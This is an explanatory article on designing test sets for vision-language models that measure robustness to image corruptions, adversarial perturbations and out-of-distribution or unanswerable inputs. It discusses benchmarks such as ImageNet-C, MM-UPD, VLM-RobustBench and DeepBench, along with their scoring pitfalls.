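# Evaluating vision-language models on adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs: how to design test sets that reveal failure

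## What is being tested, and in what terms are the results reported?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning system that takes images and text and returns either a score for how well the two match or a written answer. People use VLMs to search photo collections, caption pictures, and answer questions about charts and medical scans. Developers usually report accuracy on clear, ordinary images, which is weak evidence of how a model will handle a blurred photograph, a type of image that was rare in training, or an image that somebody altered to cause a mistake. Testing those cases requires a separate test set. The result depends on the model, on how the evaluator turns its output into a decision, and on which mistakes the evaluator counts.

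### Getting a decision out of the model

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP, the best-known VLM of the matching kind, on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one that turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector) and one that does the same for a text. Training pulls the vectors of true pairs together and pushes those of false pairs apart. To classify a photograph, the evaluator writes one sentence per candidate label, such as "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", and takes the label whose sentence lies closest to the image. In the notation of *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), slightly shortened, the rule is

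$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i} \frac{f_{\text{img}}(x) \cdot f_{\text{text}}(p(y_i))}{\|f_{\text{img}}(x)\| \, \|f_{\text{text}}(p(y_i))\|}$$

where $x$ is the image and $p(y_i)$ is the sentence for label $y_i$. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles.

This rule always picks a label from the list. If the list has only "dog" and "cat", the model labels a fox as one or the other. A softmax function can turn the similarities into probabilities that add up to one, but these depend on which labels are listed, so adding "fox" lowers the probability of "dog" for the same picture. The wording of the labels also affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Radford and colleagues improved accuracy by 1.3 percentage points by putting the bare label into the sentence "A photo of a {label}.", and by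 a further 3.5 by averaging over 80 such templates.

The other kind of VLM generates text. In the usual design, which Vo (2026) describes in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, and a language model conditions on them while it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, so an evaluator can take the answer from either the finished text or the probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) records both the letter that a parser finds in the text and the option with the highest confidence.

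Evaluators who parse answers from text must decide how to score outputs in which no answer is found. *DynaPix* (2026), which asks models to pick the image showing what happens next in a video, counts these outputs as wrong and reports the share of usable outputs alongside accuracy. That share was only 66.4% for one model, so its accuracy reflects both wrong answers and missing ones.

Reading probabilities avoids the parser and yields a graded score. Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, put yes/no questions about medical images to VLMs and computed

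$$p_{\text{norm}}(\text{yes} \mid X) = \frac{p(\text{yes} \mid X)}{p(\text{yes} \mid X) + p(\text{no} \mid X)}$$

where $X$ is the image together with the question. A model that always writes the more probable of the two words writes "yes" exactly when this score exceeds 0.5. The written answer thus has a cut-off of 0.5 built in, whether or not 0.5 suits the task. Where a model may phrase its answer in several ways ("Yes", "Yes, absolutely!"), *Visual Language Models as Zero-Shot Deepfake Detectors* (2025) adds up the probabilities of all the phrasings that mean the same thing. Both methods need access to token probabilities, which the providers of closed models do not always give.

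The choice of readout, meaning how an answer is taken from a model's output, can reverse a conclusion about the model. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, tested eleven VLMs on generated portraits whose emotions four psychology experts had rated. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' agreement with individual experts averaged 0.425 when read from parsed text, below the 0.468 at which two experts agree with each other. It rose to 0.553 when read from the probability of "yes". About half of the gain came from reading probabilities, and the rest from asking about one emotion at a time instead of requesting a list. The gain was small and inconsistent on real photographs of posed expressions, so other test sets may not show a gain this large. The result is still a reason to keep the prompt and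 the readout fixed when comparing a model's results on clean and altered images, because otherwise the difference may come from the procedure.

### One photograph, four kinds of input

An example test item is a snapshot of a brown dog on a lawn, with the question "Is there a dog in this picture?" and the correct answer "yes".

The unaltered snapshot is a *clean* input. A clean set is a collection of unaltered images with their questions and correct answers. Each image in it is a base image, which counts once however many copies an evaluator later makes of it. Clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on this set, is the reference for all other results. It can overstate how well a model uses images, because a system that says "yes" to every question about dogs gets this one right without using the picture. Two checks help detect this. The no-image baseline is the model's score when the evaluator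 removes the image and leaves only the text. A minimal pair adds a second item that differs in one respect and has a different correct answer, here the same lawn without the dog.

Now blur the snapshot, as if the photographer's hand had shaken. The result is a transformed copy, and the blur is a *corruption*: a change that imitates a camera or processing fault and that the evaluator chose without reference to the model under test. Its strength is its severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as an average,

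$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

that is, the chance that the model's decision $f$ on the corrupted image $c(x)$ equals the correct answer $y$, averaged over a set $C$ of corruptions. Ideally each corruption would weigh as much as it occurs in the world. Benchmarks usually give every type on their list equal weight, so the average describes reliability over that list and only roughly over the photographs people take.

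An attacker proceeds differently. He searches for a pattern of tiny pixel changes that turns the model's "yes" into "no", and stops when he finds one. This is an *optimised attack*. To a person the dog may look exactly as before. The corresponding quantity is a minimum,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \mathbb{P}(f(x + \delta) = y)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the pixels and $b$ the limit on its size. (Read literally, the formula applies one $\delta$ to all images. Attackers normally look for a new one each time.) It measures worst-case reliability within the limit, and a test can only approach it from above, since a search that fails leaves open that a better search would succeed.

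A model's worst-case performance can be far below its average. Earlier work cited in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) proved that a neural network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. *VisMoDAl* (2025) makes the same distinction for vision-language models. Good results on blur and noise therefore don't show that a model can withstand an adversary, and a successful attack is little evidence of how often the model fails on ordinary photographs.

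Finally, suppose the same dog on the same lawn appears in a thermal image, bright against a dark background. Nobody has damaged the image or tuned it against the model. If the training data held few thermal images, this one is *out of distribution* (OOD) because its appearance differs from that of the training data. An input can also be OOD in its content, such as an animal that the training images never showed, or in its question, such as a request to estimate the dog's weight. Results on such inputs show whether the model remains reliable in the new setting tested. They don't show whether it is reliable in other new settings, since a model may handle thermal images and fail on X-rays.

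Test sets can also include unaltered photographs chosen because models get them wrong, such as one of a dog behind a fence, half in shadow, with only its back showing. These images are called *natural adversarial examples*, and they may or may not be OOD. Because they are selected for failure, accuracy on them does not show how often a model errs in ordinary use.

Two of these designs go back to 2019. Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruption types at five severities to ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the time, made 55% as many errors as the older network AlexNet on clean images but 77% as many on corrupted ones, so it lost part of its advantage. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, instead collected photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, discarded those that ResNet-50 classified correctly,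 and picked clear images by hand from the remainder. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed the filter and 80 entered the set. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, classified about 2% of the resulting 7,500 images (ImageNet-A) correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on the usual images of the same classes. These older results concern classifiers with a fixed list of labels and are not evidence about current VLMs. Researchers have since applied the corruption design to VLMs. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 of them on 19 corruption types, and Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, used 49 kinds of alteration.

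### Counting the errors

Suppose an evaluator asks the dog question about 1,000 pictures. The 100 that contain a dog are the positives, and the other 900 are the negatives. The model gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, and the evaluator flags every picture that scores above a *threshold*. The counts below are invented.

| Threshold | Dogs flagged (true positives, TP) | Dogs missed (false negatives, FN) | Other pictures flagged (false positives, FP) | Other pictures passed (true negatives, TN) |
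|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 |

At a threshold of 0.5:

- *Recall*, or the true-positive rate, is the share of actual positives that the model flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 80%. Medical papers call it sensitivity.
- The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that the model flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 45 / 900 = 5%. Medical papers give its complement, specificity, here 95%.
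- *Precision* is the share of flagged pictures that are actual positives: TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 125 = 64%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 93.5%, but a program that answers "no" every time would score 90% and find no dogs. Google's machine-learning course therefore advises against using accuracy when one class is much larger than the other, and recommends recall when a miss is worse than a false alarm. The *prevalence* is the share of positives among all inputs, here 10%. Precision changes with prevalence even if recall and FPR stay the same.

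Lowering the same model's threshold to 0.2 finds 15 more dogs. Recall rises to 95%, but FPR rises to 20% and precision drops to about 35%. Each row of the table is an *operating point*, the pair of error rates that one fixed threshold produces. A recall figure means little without its FPR, because flagging everything gives 100% recall.

Wienholt and colleagues found that a model's built-in threshold can be badly placed. They tested MedGemma-27B, a medical VLM, on identifying normal chest X-rays. At a threshold of 0.5 it identified none of them, a recall of zero. At 0.005, recall was 94.5% with an FPR of 30.4%. The model made the opposite error when the task was to detect support devices. At 0.5 it flagged nearly every X-ray, with 99.4% recall and an FPR of 89.2%.

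They computed the *AUROC*, the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, to tell a misplaced threshold from a model that cannot do the task. It does not depend on a threshold, and guessing would give 0.5. For normal chest X-rays it was 0.921, so the scores contained a lot of information that was missing from the written answers. For signs of glaucoma in photographs of the eye it was 0.494, about the same as guessing, so no choice of threshold would fix the problem. The AUROC alone does not show how many errors a user will meet, because that depends on the threshold used.

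### Choosing on one set, measuring on another

Wienholt and colleagues found the threshold of 0.005 by trying different values on 234 X-rays and keeping the one with the highest sum of recall and specificity. The results above come from 668 other X-rays. The first group is a *validation set*, which is data used to make choices, and the second is a *test set*, which the evaluator keeps out of every choice and uses for the final measurement.

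Google's *Datasets* gives the usual reason for splitting data, which is that a model should be tested on examples it wasn't trained on. An evaluator of a finished VLM may need a split even without training anything, because choosing a prompt, readout or threshold fits the procedure to the images used to make the choice. If someone tries fifty prompts on the test set and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

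The split between validation and test data can also have less obvious problems. The 234 validation X-rays included no fractures, so they could not be used to set a threshold for fractures. In a set of tissue images, validation and test pictures may have come from the same microscope slides, and Wienholt and colleagues warn that their results there may be slightly optimistic. The overlap is even greater with transformed copies, so if the clean photo of a dog is in the validation set, its blurred copy should not be in the test set.

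A test set is a sample, so a different draw of images would give a different score. A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method whose ranges, over repeated sampling, contain the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. Averaged over all findings in the chest X-rays, MedGemma-27B's AUROC was 0.819, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.794 to 0.845. This interval accounts for the variation from sampling similar X-rays, but not for any change in performance that blurred scans or X-rays from a different hospital might cause.

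## Which images are out of distribution for a model trained on the web?

Whether a thermal image of a dog is out of distribution (OOD) depends on the model's training data. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, anyone could check the training set. It has about 1.3 million images, nearly all photographs, so sketches of the same objects were clearly OOD. VLMs learn from hundreds of millions or billions of web images, and the web has many sketches, so the same sketches may not be OOD for a VLM.

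LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs, contains millions of "renditions", meaning sketches, paintings, clip art and other pictures with simplified textures. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to separate renditions from natural photographs and ran it on a deduplicated version of LAION-400M with 200 million images. At least 7.9% of these, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

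The training data sometimes contain near-duplicates of the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a standard test set of sketches. ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 0.04% of them.

Such checks are possible because LAION is public. The training data for OpenAI's original CLIP are proprietary, and many VLMs come with little information about theirs (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025, *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*). Without that information, researchers can only guess whether an image is OOD for these models.

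### Appearance, content and question

An evaluator who can't inspect the training data can still state exactly what changed relative to the clean set.

An image can differ from the training data in *appearance*, such as a charcoal drawing of a dog, or in *content*, such as a sharp photograph of a car that went on sale after the developer collected the data. *MMKU-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark with more than 25,000 items of knowledge and 49,000 images, covers both facts the model doesn't know and facts that have changed since the model learned them. When a fact has changed, the picture may be familiar and only the correct answer new, as with a photograph of a company's headquarters and a question about who runs the company.

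A question can also make a test item difficult, even when the image is ordinary. Suppose the evaluator shows the model the snapshot of the dog and asks what breed the cat is. The question can't be answered from the picture, and the model should say so. Whether the item is strictly OOD depends on how many unanswerable questions the model was trained on. The evaluator can build the test without knowing this, because he wrote the question to be unanswerable and so knows the correct response.

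### Questions with no right answer

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, built a benchmark of this kind, MM-UPD, from MMBench, an existing set of multiple-choice questions about images. They made questions unsolvable in three ways:

- *Absent answer*: they deleted the correct option and left the wrong ones (820 questions in the first version).
- *Incompatible answers*: they replaced the options with those of a randomly chosen other question (919 questions).
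- *Incompatible image*: they paired the question with a random image (356 questions). They first dropped questions that fit almost any picture, such as whether some object is present, since "no" would then be a correct answer.

Random pairing sometimes produces a solvable question by accident, so they also checked the results by hand.

Each unsolvable question forms a minimal pair with its solvable original. The main score, *dual accuracy*, gives credit only when the model answers the original correctly and declines the unsolvable version. A model that always picks an option scores zero, and so does one that always refuses. Dual accuracy can't exceed accuracy on the original questions, so the gap between the two scores shows how much the model loses by failing to decline.

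In 2024 that gap was often very large. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, answered 74.4% of the ordinary questions correctly under a prompt suited to them, but its dual accuracy with the correct option missing was 0.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 80.0% and 49.0% on the same measures. Those models are now obsolete, but the effect of adding the option "None of the above" is still relevant to test design. It raised LLaVA-1.5's dual accuracy from 0.6% to 38.8% and lowered that of the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B from 53.2% to 29.9%. Anyone reporting results on unanswerable questions should therefore note whether the prompt offered the model a way to decline.

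In the conference version of the same work, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that most models with adequate scores on existing benchmarks still struggle significantly with MM-UPD. Step-by-step reasoning and self-checking helped the models whose weakness was in their language component. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) found a similar benefit on a different task, in which a model is given a demonstration of an activity and estimates how far along a new scene is. When the scene doesn't match the demonstration, no estimate is correct, and explicit reasoning made most models substantially better at detecting these cases. Without explicit reasoning, models did much worse when the demonstration was in text than when it was in pictures.

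Why a question is unanswerable also matters. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) adjusted the internal activations of LLaVA-1.6 7B to make it decline to answer more often when it should. On MM-UPD, this helped most when the question didn't fit the image or the options didn't fit the question, and less when the correct answer was missing from a plausible list. A likely reason is that a mismatch of topic is easy to detect, whereas a model has to work out the right answer before it can detect that it is missing. An average over the three types would hide this difference. The model is small and old by 2026 standards, so the result is weak evidence of how often the leading models fail.

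### Retraining CLIP without the look-alikes

For changes in appearance, the best evidence about how training exposure affects performance comes from two older experiments, in which researchers removed images from LAION and retrained CLIP from scratch. The experiments tested whether sketches and other renditions were unfamiliar to CLIP. It had done far better than ImageNet classifiers on these images, and many researchers took this as a sign that it could cope with unfamiliar kinds of images.

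In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the similarity $s$ of two images as the cosine similarity of their vectors from a CLIP image encoder. They then deleted every LAION image $x$ for which

$$s(t, x) > \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z)$$

for at least one test image $t$. In words, they removed every picture that was closer to a test image than anything in ImageNet's training set. The remaining data were as unlike the test set as ImageNet is, but far more numerous.

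Removing close look-alikes of ImageNet-Sketch images from CLIP's training data cut 8.3 million of about 201 million images and lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. Doing the same for ImageNet-R, a test set of varied renditions, cut 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with equal accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, would probably reach only about 14% on the sketches. Close look-alikes therefore accounted for a small part of CLIP's advantage, and the researchers credited most of the rest to the scale and diversity of the data.

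There was a gap in this argument, which they discussed themselves. If a test image is a sketch of a dog, the procedure deletes similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats, chairs and everything else. The model can still learn what sketches look like. They decided against deleting all sketches because they couldn't say where the category ends. (Does a photograph of a tattoo count?)

In a 2024 follow-up, Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers on part of them, and found that at least 6.4% of the pruned 2023 training data were still renditions. They call this *domain contamination*, meaning that the training data contain the style of the test set, even if they contain none of its images. They then trained CLIP on only the 57 million images that their classifier marked as natural with high confidence. They also cleaned the test sets, several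 of which contained pictures of the wrong type.

| Training data (57 million images in each case) | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural photographs, 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not lower accuracy on photographs. The bottom row is the better comparison, because a random sample of LAION also contains many images that are neither clearly natural nor clearly renditions. Adding renditions back to the training data restored accuracy on renditions.

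The researchers set the filter to a precision of 98% on validation data, so roughly a million of the 57 million images may not have been natural photographs. A stricter filter might have produced an even lower score on renditions. The ratio between models trained with and without renditions was stable from 4 million to 57 million training images. The researchers expect it to hold for larger sets, but that is an extrapolation, and they trained only one CLIP architecture.

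Together, the experiments suggest that CLIP needed many sketches in its training data, though they didn't have to closely resemble the test images. A high score on ImageNet-Sketch is still good evidence that a model can handle sketches, but not that it can handle a type of image absent from its training data.

Later work offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Domain-Specific Robustness Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026, under review) compares CLIP models of one architecture trained on different datasets. Models trained on carefully selected data generally did better on both clean and corrupted images than models trained on larger, noisier datasets. The exception was facial expressions, where OpenAI's original model did best. The researchers attribute this to a close match between its training data and the task, but outsiders can't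 check this because the data are proprietary.

### Looking for unfamiliar images

Few evaluators can retrain a model, so they have to choose images that are probably unfamiliar to it.

If the training data are public, a *near-duplicate search* can find test images that the model may have memorised. The evaluator turns all images into vectors and flags each test image whose vector is close to a training image's. Deleting the flagged images doesn't make the rest OOD, as the 2024 experiment shows. But the evaluator can also report accuracy by similarity to the nearest training image, which avoids having to declare each test image in or out of distribution. In the 2023 study, CLIP classified 35% of the sketches correctly when their nearest neighbour in LAION had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% when the similarity was close to 1. If the training data are secret, the evaluator can search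 LAION instead. A match suggests that the model may have seen the image, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

*Newly collected images* that have never been published won't have copies in the model's training data. Their style or subject may still be familiar, since a new photograph of a dog on a lawn resembles many old ones. Collecting and labelling them is also expensive, and once the test set is online, later models may train on it.

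*Images dated after training* are easier to collect, since the evaluator can take them from the web. They work best for changes in content, when the thing pictured didn't exist before the training data was collected. A recent upload date alone is weak evidence that an image is new, because people repost old pictures. The method also requires the developer to state truthfully when data collection ended and not to have trained the model on newer material since. The same images may be useless for testing the developer's next model, because its training data could include them.

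The web contains images from *specialist domains* such as medicine, so a model trained on it may have seen similar ones. In 2025 tests by Koddenbrock and colleagues, one CLIP model distinguished eight types of medical image, including dental X-rays and mammograms, with a balanced accuracy (the average recall across classes) of 97%. Diagnosis is much harder, and a low score there could reflect missing medical knowledge as well as unfamiliar images. *Worse than Random?* (2025) tried to separate the two by giving open models a description of each image written by GPT-4o. Performance improved by 9.44% on average, which suggests that poor visual understanding was part of the problem.

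### Starting from the intended use

DeepBench, software that Koddenbrock and colleagues published in 2025, tests a model on the kinds of image changes expected in use, which largely avoids the question of what the model saw in training. The user describes the setting in a few sentences, for example frontal knee X-rays that doctors grade for osteoarthritis. A language model, GPT-4o by default, uses this description to pick relevant corruptions from a list. The software then applies them to the user's images at several severities.

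The researchers repeated the selection ten times for each of six domains and kept the corruptions that won a majority. GPT-4o chose clouds for satellite images and never chose rain for medical ones. It followed all of the researchers' rules about which corruptions must or must not appear in a domain. In the 2026 version they tried eleven language models, and several broke some of the rules. Some large models broke them more often than mid-sized ones did. These rules test whether a selection is plausible, not whether it matches the faults in a particular clinic's X-rays or how often each fault occurs.

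The results show why the intended use matters. On facial expressions, ALIGN, a matching model, had a balanced accuracy of 65% on clean images, against 60% for CLIP, but mild noise reduced ALIGN's accuracy to near chance while CLIP stayed more stable. Someone choosing by accuracy on clean images would have picked the model more easily disrupted by noise. The 2026 version added two text-generating models, LLaVA and Gemma, and no model was best in all six domains.

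Because users often have no labelled images from their own setting, DeepBench also reports a *label-flip probability*. For an image $x$ with $K$ corrupted copies $c(x, \theta_k)$, it is

$$\text{LFP}(x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[f(c(x, \theta_k)) \neq f(x)\big]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the model's decision on the copy differs from its decision on the original, and 0 otherwise. In the 2026 tests, Koddenbrock and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.90 between this measure and balanced accuracy, and they call it a reliable substitute for labels. That is too generous when the aim is to choose between models. A model that is wrong about the original and equally wrong about every copy has a flip probability of zero. In the 2025 driving test, ALIGN and a third model, SigLIP, changed their decisions less often than CLIP but had higher error rates on the corrupted images relative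 to CLIP's. Flips can show which corruptions disturb a given model, but comparing the accuracy of two models still takes some labelled images.

DeepBench covers only changes in appearance, because none of its corruptions can add a new product to a photograph or make a question unanswerable. An evaluator can collect those cases separately by using the same description of the intended use to identify which new objects users will photograph and which questions they will ask that the picture can't answer.

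## How is a clean test set turned into a set of transformed copies?

An evaluator can take images with known correct answers and apply the changes that the intended use is likely to bring. Each original then serves as the control for its transformed copies. If a model answers correctly about a snapshot and wrongly about a blurred copy, the blur is the likely cause, because the scene, the question and the answer options are the same. Comparing sharp photographs with a separate collection of blurred ones wouldn't support that inference, since the blurred ones might show harder scenes.

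Saxena and colleagues built VLM-RobustBench on this design. Of its 49 transformations, 42 have three severities (low, mid and high) and 7, such as mirroring, are either on or off, giving 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 transformed conditions. For the first version, in March 2026, they tested 11 open models: Qwen3-VL with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, InternVL3.5 with 4, 8 and 14 billion, Molmo2 with 4 and 8 billion, Gemma 3 with 12 billion, and "Thinking" variants of the two smaller Qwen3-VL models, which reason at length before answering. The latest version, for the International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and has the same headline figures. The single-model results below come from the first version, and the averages cover its nine models without extended reasoning.

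### Choosing the clean items

The questions come from the existing benchmarks MMBench, whose questions mostly depend on the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which has harder reasoning questions from academic subjects. Asking all 4,329 MMBench questions in 133 conditions would take about 576,000 answers per model. Saxena and colleagues therefore drew 20% of each benchmark, 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, and kept the proportions of question categories and subjects. Qiu, Kan and colleagues cut their set further, to 50 questions per capability, or 8.4% of the total, in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (2025). They report the same overall trend, with the running time for one model reduced from 75 hours to 6.3.

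The published MMMU-Pro scores don't match the stated sample of 532 questions. Qwen3-VL-4B has a clean accuracy of 31.5%, but 167 correct answers out of 532 would be 31.4%, and 168 would be 31.6%. All nine clean scores fit a total of 324. Some questions may have been dropped before scoring, so an evaluator should report both how many questions were sampled and how many were used to calculate each score.

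Each question should also be impossible to answer without its image. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) checked this by hand for OCR-Robust, a benchmark of 812 questions that require reading and reasoning about text in pictures (OCR is optical character recognition). They kept only questions they judged impossible to solve without reading the image. They then gave GPT-5.4 the questions without the images, and it answered about 17% correctly. Many of the questions it got right contained all the necessary numbers in their own text. After setting such cases aside, they still suspected that the model had seen about 10% of the items in one half of the benchmark and 5% in the other during training.

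A model that can answer a question without the image will usually still answer it when the image is damaged, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Testing the model without images before making any copies finds these questions more reliably than reading through them. The evaluator can then remove them or report them separately.

### Choosing the changes and their strength

A list drawn from the intended use, as in DeepBench, suits an evaluator who wants to know how a model will do in one setting. Saxena and colleagues used a broad list instead, which is better for finding weaknesses that nobody expected. Cheng and colleagues wanted a short list that separates robust models from fragile ones, so they ran a pilot with 18 candidate transformations, 100 questions and six models. For every model, transformation and severity they computed the *retention*, accuracy on the copies divided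 by accuracy on the originals, and from it three scores:

- *Mean relative drop* is the average of one minus retention.
- *Separability* is the average difference in retention between two models.
- *Monotonicity* is the share of steps up in severity at which accuracy doesn't improve.

Pixelation had the largest mean drop, 46%, but they excluded it because it made the characters unrecognisable. From the rest they chose glass blur (the view through textured glass), motion blur, elastic deformation, colour shift and snow, balancing the three scores against coverage of different kinds of fault. They then repeated the selection on 1,000 random resamples of the pilot questions. Elastic deformation was selected in 98% of them and colour shift in only 44%, so a different colour fault might have worked equally well.

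This selection makes the test harder. The five chosen transformations have an average relative drop of 30% in the pilot, against 18% for all 18 candidates. Average scores on OCR-Robust therefore underestimate performance over the full list. They are an even worse estimate of performance on photographs that people take, and Cheng and colleagues say that they don't aim to simulate real-world degradation. The selection also depends partly on the models under test, since five of the six pilot models reappear in the final results, though this is still far from attacking a model.

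Severity needs the same care. Here are the average losses of two model families on MMBench, in percentage points:

| Transformation | Settings (low, mid, high) | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement by interpolation | ×1.5, ×3, ×6 | 2.3, 13.1, 28.7 | 3.8, 17.6, 30.6 |
| Elastic deformation | strength 30, 80, 180 | 0.8, 6.0, 25.3 | 0.8, 7.9, 26.3 |
| Glass blur | smoothing width 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 | 7.0, 5.6, 4.1 | 9.8, 8.3, 7.1 |
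| JPEG compression | quality 80, 50, 20 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 |

Mild glass blur lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points across the nine models, while the strongest JPEG compression lowered scores for these two families by less than one point. Saxena and colleagues conclude that how severe a change looks is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's performance.

Oddly, glass blur did less damage as its severity rose. The likely reason is that glass blur moves pixels around at random and then smooths the result, and the listed settings change only the smoothing. If the displacement stays the same, more smoothing may hide some of the jagged edges that the moved pixels leave. Cheng and colleagues instead raised the severity by increasing the displacement from 2 to 3 pixels. "Mild glass blur" therefore means different things in the two benchmarks, so a report has to give the settings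 and the code.

Category names can mislead in the same way. Saxena and colleagues single out geometric distortions as especially harmful, but in the reduced test of Qiu and colleagues, geometric changes did the least damage, lowering average accuracy from 65.0% to 63.9%. The findings are compatible because the categories cover different changes. Qiu and colleagues use "geometric" for changes that treat the whole picture uniformly, such as a rotation, and put local warping in a separate category, where accuracy fell to 59.3%. In VLM-RobustBench, the large geometric losses come mostly from elastic deformation, which is local warping.

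Saxena and colleagues also found that a model's losses failed to follow the order of severity in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They had fixed all random settings, but this does not justify their conclusion that the reversals reflect true model behaviour. Although a rerun would give the same copies, different questions or a different pattern of noise could still give a different order. The figures also include reversals by a single question, and most losses on MMMU-Pro are small.

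For their pilot, Cheng and colleagues tried to make severities comparable between transformations with LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing features from a neural network. They searched for the settings of each transformation that put the copies at distances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 from the originals. At these distances, frost reduced accuracy by 2% and pixelation by 46%. A measure of overall similarity can limit how much copies differ from their originals, but somebody still has to check the answers, because the measure doesn't show whether a change has erased the one digit that the question is about.

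### Checking that the answer is still correct

Suppose a picture shows a brown dog to the left of a tree. If the question is which side of the tree the dog is on, mirroring the picture changes the correct answer from "left" to "right". If the question is what colour the dog is, inverting the colours changes the answer from brown to a shade of blue. Mirroring the picture or turning it upside down also makes any writing in it hard to read.

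These changes are among the most damaging in VLM-RobustBench. On MMBench, turning the image upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, inverting its colours by 10.1, mirroring it by 6.9 and removing its colour by 3.2. Saxena and colleagues call flips and inversions trivial operations and describe losses above 10 points as catastrophic failures. But they kept the original questions and answer key for every transformation, even where the transformation had changed the correct answer, so a model could be marked wrong for correctly describing a mirrored image.

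The 10-point losses are a mixture of model errors and outdated answers, in unknown proportions. Averaged over all transformations, the MMBench category with the largest loss was image style, followed by the comparison of attributes. This suggests that outdated answers matter, because recolouring a picture or reducing its range of tones can change the right answer to a question about its style. But these categories may also just be difficult, and we can't tell from the published averages.

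Enlargement is stronger evidence of a weakness in the models, because it doesn't swap an image's sides or change its colours, and a person can still read an enlarged sign. Enlargement by a factor of six was the worst condition on MMBench for all 11 models, lowering their scores by 26.3 to 33.9 points. Saxena and colleagues suspect that interpolation produces image patches unlike those the visual encoder learned from. The cause could also be software that runs before the encoder and shrinks or cuts up very large images. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by saving and inspecting the image that reaches the encoder.

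Before testing any model on the copies, the evaluator should check, for each combination of transformation and question type, whether the original answer is still correct. If the answer changes predictably, as it can when an image is mirrored, the evaluator can correct the answer key, and the original and its copy then form a minimal pair. If the copy no longer contains the answer, the evaluator should leave it out of the accuracy score but could add it to a set of unanswerable questions like those in MM-UPD.

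People who haven't seen the originals should then answer a sample of the most severely transformed copies. If they give the original answers, the answer key still holds for the copies. If their accuracy falls from 98% to 80%, a similar drop in a model's accuracy doesn't indicate a weakness specific to the model.

The published benchmarks did less than this. Qiu and colleagues capped the severity of many corruptions at the point where people could still recognise the image, but a person can recognise a receipt without being able to read its total. For OCR-Robust, two graduate students reviewed the generated questions and answers on clean images, and agreed well on the 20% that both reviewed. Cheng and colleagues say the text in the copies is legible at the lower severities but don't claim this for the highest, so some of the losses there may be on text that nobody could read.

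The same rule applies to changes in the question. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2023), Chen, Gu and colleagues applied 35 kinds of text corruption, including typing errors, rewording and the removal of nouns, and required the altered text to keep its meaning. Removing nouns can break that requirement, since taking "dog" out of "Is there a dog in this picture?" changes the question.

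### Making the copies and running the conditions

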